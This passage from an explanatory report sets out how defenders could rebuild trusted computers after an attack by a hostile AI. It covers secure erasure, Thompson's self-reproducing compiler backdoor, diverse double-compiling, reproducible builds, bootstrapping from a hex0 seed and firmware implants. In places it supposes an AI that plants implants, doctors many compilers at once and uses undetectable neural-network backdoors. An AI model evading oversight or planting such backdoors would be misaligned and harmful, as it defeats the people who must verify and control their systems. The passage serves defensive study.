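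It is unclear how well these rates would hold against a hostile AI's implants, because detection rates depend heavily on the sample. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reported that an AI agent caught 83% of the malicious files in a public collection of Windows drivers, while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the agent found only 26% of the malware among about 4,000 harder files that automated systems had failed to classify. Implants designed to survive a clean-up would presumably resemble the harder files. Detection may be even more difficult in AI models themselves, since researchers have built back doors in neural networks that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect (covered in a later section).

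### Leaving an implant nowhere to hide

A defender can avoid the search altogether by filling the device's memory so completely that there is no room for an implant. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, worked this out for small devices such as industrial sensors. A trusted computer, the verifier, does the following with a device that has *n* bits of writable memory:

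1. The verifier sends *n* random bits, and the device writes them over everything in its memory.
2. The device sends all *n* bits back, and the verifier checks them.
3. The verifier sends the new software, which the device stores.
4. The device confirms that it received the software, with a hash if the connection might introduce errors.

If an implant occupies *b* of the device's *n* bits of memory, only *n* − *b* bits are left for the random data. The device can then be in at most 2^(*n*−*b*) states, so it can give at most that many answers. There are 2^*n* equally likely random strings, so it answers correctly with a probability of at most 2^−*b*. For an implant of 100 bytes, that is 2^−800. Compression doesn't help, because random data can't be reliably compressed. More intelligence or computing power doesn't help either.

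Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also give a shorter version. The device returns only a *message authentication code*, a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key, and the key is the last bits of the random data. With an ordinary hash, an implant could update the calculation as the data arrived and throw the data away. Because the key comes last, the device can't start the calculation until it has stored everything else. This version relies on ordinary cryptography, so, unlike the full version's, its guarantee depends on the attacker's computing power. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest of three codes took another 28.

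The proof depends on four assumptions. The verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has, because an implant could remain in any uncounted memory. The device needs a little read-only memory, which the attacker can't change, to hold the code that runs the protocol. The attacker must not have altered the hardware. And the device must have no outside help, because otherwise it could store the random data on another computer, keep its implant, and fetch the data back when needed.

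Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio to cut off a helper. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) covers the case where an attacker has access to the connection. Another approach is to time a series of quick questions and answers, so that a distant helper's reply would arrive too late.

### Checking a whole computer at once

An ordinary computer is hard to erase completely because its network card, disk and USB controllers have their own processors and memory. The main processor often can't read these directly, and implants in them can survive a restart. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) presents a protocol for such a machine. It aims to establish a root of trust without relying on secret keys, special security chips or any limit on the attacker's computing power. A root of trust is the component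 that one assumes is correct and from which trust in everything else derives.

The verifier first has every device in the computer fill its memory with contents the verifier has chosen. It then sends each device fresh random numbers, enough to fill all the processor's general-purpose registers (the few storage slots inside the processor itself). Each device must use them to calculate

*H* = (*v*_d ⊕ *s*_d)·*x*^d + … + (*v*_1 ⊕ *s*_1)·*x* + (*v*_0 ⊕ *s*_0) mod *p*

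Here *v*_i is the content of memory word *i*, *x* is one of the random numbers, the device derives each *s*_i from the others, and *p* is a large prime. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can work out the right answer and exactly how long the calculation should take.

The fastest method is Horner's rule, which repeatedly multiplies a running total by *x* and adds the next term. Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed model of a real processor, an attacker has at most a 3/*p* chance of getting the right answer with less memory or in less time. An implant takes up memory and needs time to reproduce the memory words it has displaced, so the answer will almost certainly be wrong or late. Because the bound is exact, the verifier doesn't need to allow the extra time that made earlier timing schemes fail.

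All the devices must also run the calculation at the same time. Otherwise a compromised network card could wait until the main processor had passed, reinfect it, and erase the evidence before running the calculation itself. For a 64-bit machine with up to 16 processor cores and controllers, the chance that malware survives one run is below 2^−55.

Gligor and Woo timed the calculation on a small circuit board with 512 megabytes of memory, and it took close to 700 seconds. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has 32 times as much memory to process, although its processor would be faster. The protocol also has to clear or disable the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories whose contents would distort the timing. Clearing them is better where it works, because disabling the data cache alone made the calculation about 24 times slower on the test board.

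On a modern PC, giving the verifier the information and access it needs is a bigger obstacle than speed. It needs exact specifications for the chipset and every controller, which manufacturers seldom publish in full, and a direct, very fast connection that doesn't run through any controller under test. Gligor and Woo imagine a separate processor attached to the computer's main internal connection, similar to the management processors that Intel and AMD build in, but without the flaws that have let attackers plant malware in those. Few PCs have such a processor, and someone would first have to establish that the verifier itself was clean.

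The hospital group could therefore prove a simple sensor free of implants much more easily than any of its four thousand PCs. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) pursues a software root of trust for embedded devices, which include medical instruments.

Gligor and Woo also leave open whether the software the owner loads next can be trusted. If a compromised compiler produced that software, the hospital would install a back door on a machine it had just proved empty.

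## Compilers that hide backdoors, and how to expose them

A hospital could wipe a machine, read the source code of all the software it planned to install, and compile that code itself. This would still fail if an attacker had altered the compiler.

A compiler produces a file of processor instructions called a *binary*. The compiler is itself a binary, so it had to be compiled too. Programmers have to write a language's first compiler in another language, but once it works they usually rewrite it in its own language and use each version to compile the next. This is convenient and makes the compiler faster, because it benefits from its own latest improvements. As a result, every compiler binary descends from a long line of older binaries.

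### Ken Thompson's attack

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger in 1974, in a security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. As Wheeler (2009) recounts in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, they noted that an intruder could put a trap door in the Multics compiler for the language PL/I. That compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the trap door could copy itself into each new version. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He explained it in three stages:

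1. **A program that reproduces itself.** A program can print its own complete source code. It stores its text with a placeholder at the point where the stored text belongs. When it runs, it prints the text and fills the placeholder with another copy of the same text.
2. **Taught behaviour.** C programmers write `\n` for a line break, which Unix stores as the number 10. A compiler's source code can define `\n` simply as `\n`, but an older compiler that has never met the symbol will reject this. The programmer therefore writes 10, compiles once, and then changes the source to `\n`. The new binary already contains the number and passes it on to its successors, although the source no longer mentions it.
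3. **The doctored compiler.** The attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source. When it compiles the login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password. When it compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules, using the self-reproduction trick. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the binary and restores the original source.

From then on, people can read the source of both programs without finding anything wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source produces another doctored compiler. Thompson's version also tampered with the disassembler, which displays a binary's instructions in readable form, so that it would not show the added code.

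Thompson kept the code for decades and said in 2023 that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, then asked for it and published it with a commentary in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code is only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, and the file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975.

The backdoor code compares each line of source the compiler reads with a few fixed pieces of text. It does not otherwise analyze the program. One piece of text is the line in the login program that encrypts the password a user has typed. When that line appears, the compiler adds instructions to accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. The code does nothing when a programmer asks to see the source text after the compiler's first stage, because the additions would be visible there.

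Cox ran the attack on a simulated 1970s Unix system. After installing the doctored compiler, he recompiled the compiler and the login program from clean source, and could still log in as administrator with the secret password. He also wrote a working version for today's Go compiler.

Thompson had let another Bell Labs group take a copy of the doctored compiler. Wheeler writes that the attack was never detected, but in Cox's account the group noticed that its compiler grew whenever it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code, and eventually broke the attack's ability to reproduce. Thompson says they never found out what it was. Defenders can't count on a bug like that. They also can't count on the attack breaking when somebody rewords a line it looks for, because, as Wheeler points out, an attacker can include many different triggers.

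### Diverse double-compiling

*Diverse double-compiling* tests a compiler for a backdoor by compiling its source twice, starting with a different compiler, and comparing the result with the original binary. Compiling only once isn't enough, because two compilers will turn the same source into different instructions even if neither has a backdoor. Henry Spencer sketched the idea online in 1998, and Wheeler named it, proved that it works and tried it out.

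Let *A* be the binary of the suspect compiler and *s* the source code it supposedly came from. *T* is a second, independent compiler that can compile *s*. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that a compiler *X* produces from *s*. If *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the test is:

1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that the result, c(*s*, *A*), is identical to *A*. If it isn't, the defender probably has the wrong source or settings and should sort that out first.
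2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B* = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* with *B* to get *C* = c(*s*, *B*).
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit for bit.

*B* will look nothing like *A*, because a different compiler made it. But if *A* hasn't been doctored, the two behave the same way, since they come from the same source. Given the same input, they must then produce the same output, so *C* and *A* will be identical. If *A* has been doctored, it can't influence *C*, because steps 2 and 3 don't use *A*.

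Thompson's compiler makes a convenient example. In Cox's simulation, the clean binary took up 10,724 bytes and the doctored one 12,918. Suppose that a defender has the clean source and a second compiler, and that the second compiler turns the source into a binary of 14,000 bytes (an invented figure):

| | If *A* is clean | If *A* is doctored |
|---|---|---|
| Size of *A* | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
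| Step 1: c(*s*, *A*) | 10,724 bytes, identical to *A* | 12,918 bytes, identical to *A* |
| Step 2: *B* = c(*s*, *T*) | 14,000 bytes | 14,000 bytes |
| Step 3: *C* = c(*s*, *B*) | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Step 4: *C* against *A* | Identical | Different |

The doctored compiler passes step 1 because it puts its back door into the new copy. It fails step 4 because *B* follows the clean source and has no back door to add.

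Many compilers were built by an older version with different source, *p*. In that case, the defender compiles *p* in step 2, so that *C* = c(*s*, c(*p*, *T*)), and has to read both *p* and *s*. Otherwise an attacker could put self-reproducing malicious code in *p* and delete it from *s*. The newer binary would still contain the code and would pass the test, because *C* would contain it too. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack.

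### Trying it on real compilers

Wheeler's first trial was on tcc, a small C compiler, and the files did not match even though nobody had tampered with them. One cause was a bug in how tcc handled certain numbers, and the other was two bytes of leftover memory that tcc copied into its output. After Wheeler worked around both in the source, the files matched.

The second trial used two small Lisp compilers, one of which another researcher had doctored to attack a login program. The clean compiler passed and the doctored one failed. The part that differed contained a pattern for recognising the login program, which made the attack obvious.

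Wheeler then tested GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, using an Intel compiler as *T*. The final files were identical, but achieving that result took a lot of work. GCC's build process had been copying one component from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation. Wheeler had also built the GCC binary himself for the test. An attempt to check the binaries supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, had failed because the project hadn't recorded exactly how it built them. Defenders who need this test after an attack will depend on build records made beforehand.

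### What a match proves

Wheeler gave a formal proof that, under certain assumptions, a match means that *A* does what its source code says. The main assumptions are:

- Compilation is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.
- The defender has the right source and settings. With GCC these included the name of the folder it was built in, which ended up in the binary.
- *T* interprets the source as its programmers intended.
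- Neither *T* nor the computer running the test contains a back door that would affect the result in the same way as one in *A*.

Under the last assumption, *T* can still contain many back doors aimed at other programs, as long as they don't affect this compilation. Cox adds that the defender doesn't need to know which of the two compilers is suspect. If the outputs match, both compilers are clean or both contain the same back door.

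The main problem with using *T* for everything is that the defender would again rely on a single unchecked compiler. *T* may also be slow or lack features.

A match also doesn't show that the source code is harmless. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that was discovered in 2016 to be quietly adding data-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. The test would not normally reveal such behaviour. A match only means that people can look for malicious behaviour in the source code, which is far easier to read than a binary.

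### If the attacker can reach every compiler

If an attacker has put the same backdoor into every compiler the defenders can get, the test will pass despite the backdoor. Wheeler considered this and concluded that the defenders have the advantage. The attacker has to compromise every compiler the defenders might choose, and each must insert exactly the same code into *A*. The defenders choose after the attack, and can write their own compiler that nobody else has seen. It can be very slow and needs to compile only one program.

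That argument seems weaker against an AI. Part of the protection comes from the effort of doctoring each extra compiler, and an AI that can run as thousands of copies can put in much more effort. Defenders should therefore take less reassurance from the number of compilers available for download than they did in 2009. But an AI still can't use a network to alter a disc in a locked cupboard, and it can't alter a compiler nobody has written yet.

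Old compilers are useful here because a compiler that predates *A* is very unlikely to contain code for recognising it. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), Wheeler warns that this works only if the copy is really that old, and recommends protected original media over a fresh download. If an old compiler can't compile modern source, the defender can use it to build an intermediate compiler that can.

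To protect against an implant in the computer running the test, *T* can run on a machine with another type of processor and produce a *B* that runs there too. An implant written for one type of processor usually won't run on the other. *B* still generates code for *A*'s processor, because *s* specifies that target, so the comparison works as before. Simulating the second machine in software gives some of the same protection, but the computer running the simulation could still interfere.

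The defender can also disguise the source before giving it to *T*, for instance by renaming variables and reordering statements where the order doesn't matter. This doesn't change how *B* behaves, so *C* should come out the same, but the source would no longer contain the text that triggers Thompson's code. A more sophisticated implant could examine what a program does instead of how it is worded. The limits on virus detectors from the previous section also apply to implants, so none can recognise every possible compiler, but one might still recognise the compilers that defenders are likely to write.

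### Rebuilding everything else

A sound compiler can still produce a compromised program if an attacker tampers with the server that runs it, as spies did at SolarWinds. *Reproducible builds* help expose such tampering. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same specified environment gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Independent groups can then repeat the build on their own machines and compare the hash of their result with the hash of the published program.

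Small differences in the build environment often prevent binaries from matching. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists timestamps and the names of build folders as the most common causes. In Cox's simulation, two otherwise identical binaries differed in six bytes because the compiler had recorded the name of the source file.

Independent rebuilding catches an implant on a single build server or a program swapped after the build. Like SolarWinds' comparison of its own builds, it misses malicious source code and a doctored compiler that all the rebuilders use. Reproducible builds therefore don't replace diverse double-compiling, which itself needs the compiler's build to be reproducible.

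Users can require a confirmed rebuild before installing any software. The June 2026 report from the Reproducible Builds project (2026) describes a demonstration of this for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Before installing a package (a program or component in Debian's standard format), the computer requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders that they reproduced it. The installation fails if the package, or any other package it needs, lacks confirmation.

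### Debian's rule and its results

In May 2026 Debian's software began keeping new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, if they can't be reproduced. It also blocks updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Gevers (2026) announced the change in *bits from the release team*, writing that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can request exceptions. Packages already in testing that have never been reproducible may stay for now.

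Levsen gave these rates on May 9, 2026. They come from a service that tries to recreate the packages Debian actually distributes:

| Debian release | Packages for standard 64-bit PCs | Packages that work on any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Forky (in preparation) | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Trixie (current stable release) | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for Trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

Older figures rose from 93.2% for Stretch (2017) to 96.9% for Bookworm (2023), but they aren't directly comparable with newer ones because they come from a stress test that varies the build conditions.

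The rate for security updates is the most worrying for recovery because a hospital would install those first, although only 15 source packages for standard PCs were failing. High rates also protect less than they appear to, because an attacker who can choose where to hide would pick a package that is not reproducible. On an example computer in Levsen's slides, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible.

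### Python packages

The results are much worse for Python, the main programming language for AI work. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages written purely in Python, using two automated tools. Macaron rebuilt 68.0% of them and oss-rebuild 56.5%, but only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were byte-for-byte identical to the published version. With either tool, defenders could confirm only about one release in ten.

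This isn't evidence of widespread tampering. Debian records the environment in which it built each package, whereas Python packages seldom come with such a record. Macaron often couldn't find the source. For one package, it picked a snapshot of the code from just before the programmers updated the version number, so it built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. Many of the other mismatches came from descriptive files, such as one that names the tool used to package the release. Each package also contains a list of its files' hashes, so a harmless change in one file also changes the list.

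Dietrich and White therefore wrote a program that ignores differences it can explain as harmless. For example, it strips comments and formatting from Python code before comparing hashes. It judged 60.2% of macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's equivalent to the published version, counting only rebuilds that started from matching source. This is a big improvement, but unlike an exact match, it requires defenders to trust the rules for what counts as harmless, and an attacker will look for a gap in them.

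Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. According to a summary by Reproducible Builds, 83% could still be rebuilt, and 94% of those (about 78% of the total) were identical. Most failures happened because other software the build needed was no longer available. An organisation that wants to check its programs after an attack should therefore store everything needed to build them, not just the source code.

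## Rebuilding software from a few hundred readable bytes

To test a suspect compiler by diverse double-compiling, a hospital needs a second compiler, but every compiler it could download is a large binary produced by an older one. Several open-source projects avoid relying on such binaries by following the rebuilding strategy from the first section. They start with a program of a few hundred bytes and build successive tools from readable source code until they have a modern compiler that can build everything else. Programmers call this process *bootstrapping* and the first program the *bootstrap seed*. A back door like Thompson's passes from each compiler binary to the one it builds, so it cannot enter a chain that never uses an older compiler.

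### Turning digits into bytes

Most of these projects start with hex0, part of a set of small tools called stage0 that Jeremiah Orians created. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits (base 16, with the letters A to F standing for 10 to 15) and writes one byte for each pair, skipping spaces and comments. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), an announcement from a project that maintains a version of Linux, shows this line of hex0's own source:

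`58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments`

hex0 ignores everything from the `#` onwards. The digits 5 and 8 stand for 5 × 16 + 8 = 88, so it writes one byte with the value 88, or 01011000 in binary. A PC's processor treats that byte as an instruction to fetch a number from a working area of memory called the stack. The comment tells human readers what the number is for.

A person can check the hex0 binary against its source two digits at a time, without relying on a compiler's translation. The chapter *The Full-Source Bootstrap* in Guix's manual gives this as the reason for counting the seed as source code. hex0 can also build itself from its source, but that proves little, because a doctored hex0 could reinsert its own alterations. A better test is to make the binary without hex0, which the manual does with two standard Unix tools, one to delete the comments and one to convert the digits.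 The Reproducible Builds mailing-list discussion *verifiable source-only bootstrap from scratch* mentions another way that needs only a command shell.

### From hex0 to a modern compiler

Jumps are the most tedious part of writing hex0. A jump makes the processor continue at another point in the program, and the programmer has to count how many bytes away that point is. Adding an instruction in between means counting again. The next few tools take over this work, as different ways of writing the same jump show:

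| Tool | The jump | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | `74 14` | Converts digits only. The programmer has counted 20 bytes, which is 14 in hexadecimal. |
| hex1 | `0F84 %b` | Calculates the distance to a place labelled `b`. Labels have one character. |
| hex2 | `74 !loop_options_done` | Allows labels of any length. |
| M0 | `je %loop_options_done` | Lets the programmer define `je` once as `0F84` and use the name from then on. |

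(`74` and `0F84` are the short and long forms of the same instruction.) M0 is a *macro assembler*, meaning it replaces names with the digits they stand for.

The developers wrote these early files by hand. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), Andrius Štikonas explains that they first write and test a program with an ordinary assembler, then convert it one level at a time. Only three programs need converting all the way down to hex0: hex0 itself, hex1, and a minimal shell that runs a list of commands.

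The chain then moves to C, the language of most basic system software:

1. **A small C compiler**, written in M0's assembly language, handles a limited part of C. One developer in the channel considers this the biggest jump in the chain.
2. **M2-Planet** handles more of C. Its own source uses only the features that the small compiler understands.
3. **GNU Mes** is an interpreter for another language, Scheme, in about 5,000 lines of simple C. It comes with MesCC, a more complete C compiler written in Scheme.
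4. **TinyCC** is a compact compiler that handles most of standard C. The developers had to patch it so that MesCC could compile it, and they then recompile it several times to add features such as fractional numbers.
5. **Old versions of GCC** come next. Since 2013, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a larger language that TinyCC can't handle. The chain therefore builds a version from before the change, which can compile C++ and so build newer versions.

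Much of the remaining work is of this kind, because software that once needed only a C compiler now needs many other tools. Building the standard Linux C library, for example, has required Python since 2018. live-bootstrap, a project that rebuilds a small Linux system from source in more than 150 steps, builds eight versions of Python and seven of Perl, because each version can build only a somewhat newer one.

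### What the sizes count

Guix used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries, including a compiler, a shell and the C library. The Guix project put the equivalent for traditional Linux distributions at about 550 MB. In April 2023, the project replaced its binaries with a 357-byte version of hex0, from which it could build more than 22,000 packages.

The 357-byte figure leaves out the program that carried out the instructions for building the first packages. In 2023 this program was a 25 MB binary, about 70,000 times the size of the seed, and a doctored copy could have altered any of those packages.

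Nix, a similar system for building software, uses a 256-byte version of hex0. On January 28, 2026, its developers adopted a source bootstrap for x86, the processor family in most PCs, and removed the ready-made binaries it replaced. According to NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), the chain still needs a running Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and a working copy of Nix. The compilers for the Rust and Go languages also still start from ready-made binaries. An independent Rust compiler could replace the Rust binary, but it was so far behind that the developers would have had to build about 20 versions of Rust in turn.

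A person can read a seed of either 357 or 256 bytes, so the difference hardly matters for security. The other software that runs during the build matters much more. *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (Zakaria, August 2026) describes a chain that ends in version 22 of Clang, a widely used modern compiler. The build produces a list of every program it runs but did not build itself, which contains only the seed and the host computer's command shell. The build also depends on the host's kernel, which isn't on the list.

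### Helsing reads the seed

Helsing, a European defence company that builds its software with Nix, audited the 256-byte seed at the start of the chain. Helsing's *Trusting trust* divides the seed into 84 bytes of headers, which tell Linux how to load the program, and 172 bytes of instructions. The instructions make five system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. The seed passed all 121 of the reviewers' checks.

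The reviewers then checked the system calls of hex1, hex2, M0, the small C compiler and a tool that joins files. None used the network or started other programs without reason. They also compared each early tool with two other versions of the same program in assembly language, so that a change to only one version would stand out.

The audit found only minor problems, none of which Helsing considered a vulnerability. The tools run from writable memory, which is poor practice but matters little for a program that runs once and exits. The early assemblers don't detect missing input files, and one instruction had a misleading name.

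Helsing ran the chain inside a copy of Nix that it had compiled from source, so the chain still depended on the compiler it used, which came from an ordinary Linux distribution. If that compiler had a back door, Nix could tamper with everything it builds. Helsing says the remedy is to rebuild Nix with the tools from the audited chain and compare the result with the original copy, but it had not yet done this.

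The audit is good evidence about the smallest programs but much weaker evidence about the whole chain, because the system-call checks end before M2-Planet and most of the code comes after that point. Helsing also describes the seed as something "a human and their agent companion can fully read", so an AI agent probably helped with the audit. After an attack by AI, a hospital would want people to repeat the audit without AI help, which is feasible for 256 bytes.

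### Starting from a boot sector

A compromised kernel could alter a compiler as the build writes it to disk. That compiler could then pass the alteration on to a new kernel it builds. Checking hashes on the same machine wouldn't reveal this, as a participant in the Guix channel pointed out.

live-bootstrap can do without an existing kernel. It starts from builder-hex0, a program that fits in a *boot sector*, the first 512 bytes of a disk, which an older PC loads and runs when it is switched on. The build then proceeds as follows:

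1. builder-hex0 reads the hex0 source of a very small kernel from the disk, converts it to bytes and runs it.
2. That kernel, which has its own simple shell and keeps its files in memory, runs the build up to TinyCC.
3. TinyCC builds Fiwix, a kernel that imitates a 1990s version of Linux and is much simpler than today's. The computer switches to Fiwix without restarting from other software.
4. Under Fiwix, the chain builds GCC and then Linux, which takes over for the remaining steps.

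Jansen's university thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* (2025), extended this chain to NixOS, a full Linux distribution based on Nix. Three runs in a virtual machine with no network connection each took between 17 and 18 hours. The chain also worked on a Lenovo laptop, except that the last step needed the internet to fetch software for the laptop's hardware. The resulting system still relied on a prebuilt Rust compiler, so it was not built entirely from source. Jansen also produced an installer that lets other computers skip the first part of the chain.

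The hospital group couldn't rebuild its Windows PCs this way, because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. Faase (2024) says in *Hackfest, 29 September 2024, 12:00* that there is no way to verify that a closed-source system is reliable. Orians points out that a trusted chain can be used to check others. For its Linux servers, the hospital group could therefore take its second compiler for diverse double-compiling from the chain and, if the test succeeds, keep using its ordinary compiler. This would be quicker than running everything from the chain.

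### A faster chain, and other processors

live-bootstrap works only on x86 processors, and its early steps use the older 32-bit instructions. It also needs a PC that can start from a traditional boot sector, which some newer machines can't.

A project called shpack, announced in June 2026, avoids the 32-bit steps. According to the Guix channel logs, it reached GCC 4.7 in two and a half minutes on both 64-bit x86 and 64-bit ARM, the processor family used in phones and Apple's computers. Three days later its author reported that it could build GCC 16 and a recent C library in under 30 minutes. Part of the speed comes from replacing Mes, whose C compiler runs in a Scheme interpreter, with a compiler written in C.

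shpack gives up some assurance in return. It needs a running Linux kernel, and it includes some C files that another program generated, whereas live-bootstrap insists on generating such files itself. Its author wrote it for users of shared supercomputers, who have to trust the machine's kernel and firmware anyway. A live-bootstrap developer objected to ranking the projects, because they have different goals. For a hospital recovering from an attack, the kernel matters more than speed, since the attacker may have altered it.

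The old GCC version that Guix used as a stepping stone doesn't support RISC-V, a processor design that anyone may use without a licence. The first official version that does support it requires a C++ compiler to build, so Ekaitz Zarraga added RISC-V support to an older GCC. Zarraga's *Bootstrapping path discovered for RISC-V 64bit* reports that the resulting chain had reached GCC 9 by 2024. Guix had still not adopted it in January 2026.

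Work on ARM is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 developers had a draft of Mes for 64-bit ARM and a proposed chain for Nix. Another developer completed abuild, a prototype that works on four types of processor, including 64-bit ARM and RISC-V, and gets from the firmware to Mes without an existing operating system. The developer warned in the Guix channel that the new kernels were probably slow and buggy, having run only as far as Mes.

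An organisation that needs ARM software immediately can build it on an x86 machine. Jansen built a NixOS installer this way, and it started successfully on a Raspberry Pi, a small ARM computer. But the organisation then has to trust the x86 machine as well as the ARM one.

### Getting the seed onto the machine

live-bootstrap can't start on an empty computer. Someone has to write builder-hex0 and the source code for the later steps to a disk, using a computer that already works. The introduction to *live-bootstrap* calls this an unsolved problem. If the hospital prepares the disk on a compromised PC, an implant could alter the files on their way to it.

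The boot sector is the easier part to protect. According to *Update Pythonless bootstrap instructions* (Googulator, 2024), the project has not supplied it as a finished binary since April 2024. Users produce it from the hex0 text with standard tools or by hand, and they can do this on several unrelated computers and compare the results. Distrust, which maintains another bootstrapped Linux system, says that system's first stage had the same hash when produced on three different Linux distributions.

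GCC's source code is too long to type in by hand, so live-bootstrap checks each source archive against a list of hashes, using a hash program built earlier in the chain. The list must then be trustworthy, so the hospital needs a copy of it from before the attack, ideally on paper (a later section covers how to store the source itself).

The firmware and processor must also be trusted, and an implant in the firmware would already be running when the firmware loads the boot sector. Jansen considers this a more realistic danger than tampering during preparation, and says that software can't prevent it. Running the first steps on much simpler hardware, which a later section describes, would leave less to trust.

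### Readable source is not read source

A clean bootstrap, like a match in diverse double-compiling, shows only that the binaries correspond to their source code. People would still have to search the millions of lines in Linux and GCC for back doors. One participant in the Guix channel doubts that people can do this reliably and cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code.

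A 2024 attack supports this doubt. Someone using the name Jia Tan added a back door to xz, a compression program that many Linux systems include. Faase notes that the back door entered during the build, through a modified script that came only with the release archives. Jansen adds that nobody found the hidden code when it first appeared in the public source. A developer discovered it later, after noticing a remote-login program behaving oddly. A bootstrap chain that included an affected version would have built the back door as the attacker intended.

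People can share and repeat audits. A source archive with a given hash is the same for everyone, so a careful review helps everyone who uses that archive, and anyone who doubts the review can redo it. *Reviewing live-bootstrap* (Faase, 2025) describes two years spent studying stage0 to find out which sources it depends on and how to review them. With a grant from the NLnet Foundation, Faase also published *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, which sets out the sources, processes and results for the early chain so that others can follow each step.

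That work led Faase to write the C compiler that shpack uses. Reviewing Mes means reading both its interpreter and a C compiler written in Scheme, which is a lot of work. Faase's *MES-replacement project* aims to be easier to check, and it labels the instructions it generates with the line of C they came from.

The age of some of the code also helps, as it does with old compilers. Some tools in the chain date from the 1990s, so reviewers with authentic copies could concentrate on recent code. However, there is a great deal of recent code, and it includes the programs that a hospital uses every day.

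The developers disagree about whether AI may write parts of the chain. Orians would count anything that a human didn't write as precompiled code, because whatever produced it could have inserted a back door. Others ask only that a person be able to review or maintain it. Zakaria used a language model to finish the chain that ends in Clang. The developer of abuild admits to not understanding parts of some builder-hex0 variants and to being unable to maintain those variants without help. Orians's rule seems right for the first few kilobytes, where following it is practical and a mistake would affect everything built on them.

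## Firmware implants that survive reinstallation

Rebuilding software from a readable seed does not replace the old firmware that starts the machine. On a modern PC, the main firmware, which follows a standard called UEFI, sets up the hardware, then finds and loads the operating system. This firmware is one of several places where a computer keeps code that an attacker can rewrite.

### Where a computer keeps rewritable code

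UEFI firmware sits on the motherboard in a *flash chip*, a memory chip that keeps its contents without power. Intel PCs divide this chip into regions. One holds the UEFI firmware, another holds data for the built-in network port, and a third holds the software of the *Management Engine*, a small separate processor that can run while the main processor is off.

The *boot partition* is a small area of the disk that holds the first programs the firmware loads from disk. Disk controllers and many network cards also have their own rewritable firmware.

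Most servers also have a *management controller*, a separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026), a presentation by the firmware security company Binarly, reports that one controller's software came to 8.9 million lines when converted back into C, compared with 6.5 million for a standard Linux kernel.

The usual repairs remove an implant from some of these places and leave it in others:

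| Location of the implant | Reinstalling the operating system | Fitting a new disk | Updating the motherboard's firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot partition | Usually removes it, if the technician formats the whole disk | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Flash chip, UEFI region | Leaves it | Leaves it | Removes it only if the update rewrites the whole region |
| Flash chip, Management Engine region | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it unless the update covers this region too |
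| Server's management controller | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it (the controller has its own updates) |
| Disk controller | Leaves it | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Network card | Leaves it | Leaves it | Usually leaves it (a separate card has its own updates) |

Even the right update may not remove an implant, because the old firmware often helps install the new version. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in the management controllers of HP servers. It blocked firmware updates and falsely reported to administrators that the updates had succeeded.

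### Implants that researchers have found

The earliest of these implants infected disks. *Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes two modules that a very capable spying group used to rewrite disk firmware. Their compilation dates were in 2010 and 2013. The older module worked on six categories of drive and the newer one on twelve, including drives from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. Both could create a hidden storage area that survived formatting. If the dates are genuine, the first module went unreported for more than four years. Kaspersky counted over 500 victims of the group but found only a few targeted with these modules. *Drive Firmware Security*, by trulycrisp, points out that the public details cover the installers and not the altered firmware, so anyone checking a disk today has no published example of an infected one.

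LoJax is the best-documented implant in a motherboard's flash chip. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) attributes it to Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, the group that the US Justice Department blamed for hacking the Democratic National Committee. The idea came from LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program that laptop makers put in firmware so that a thief can't remove it by reinstalling Windows. The implant worked as follows:

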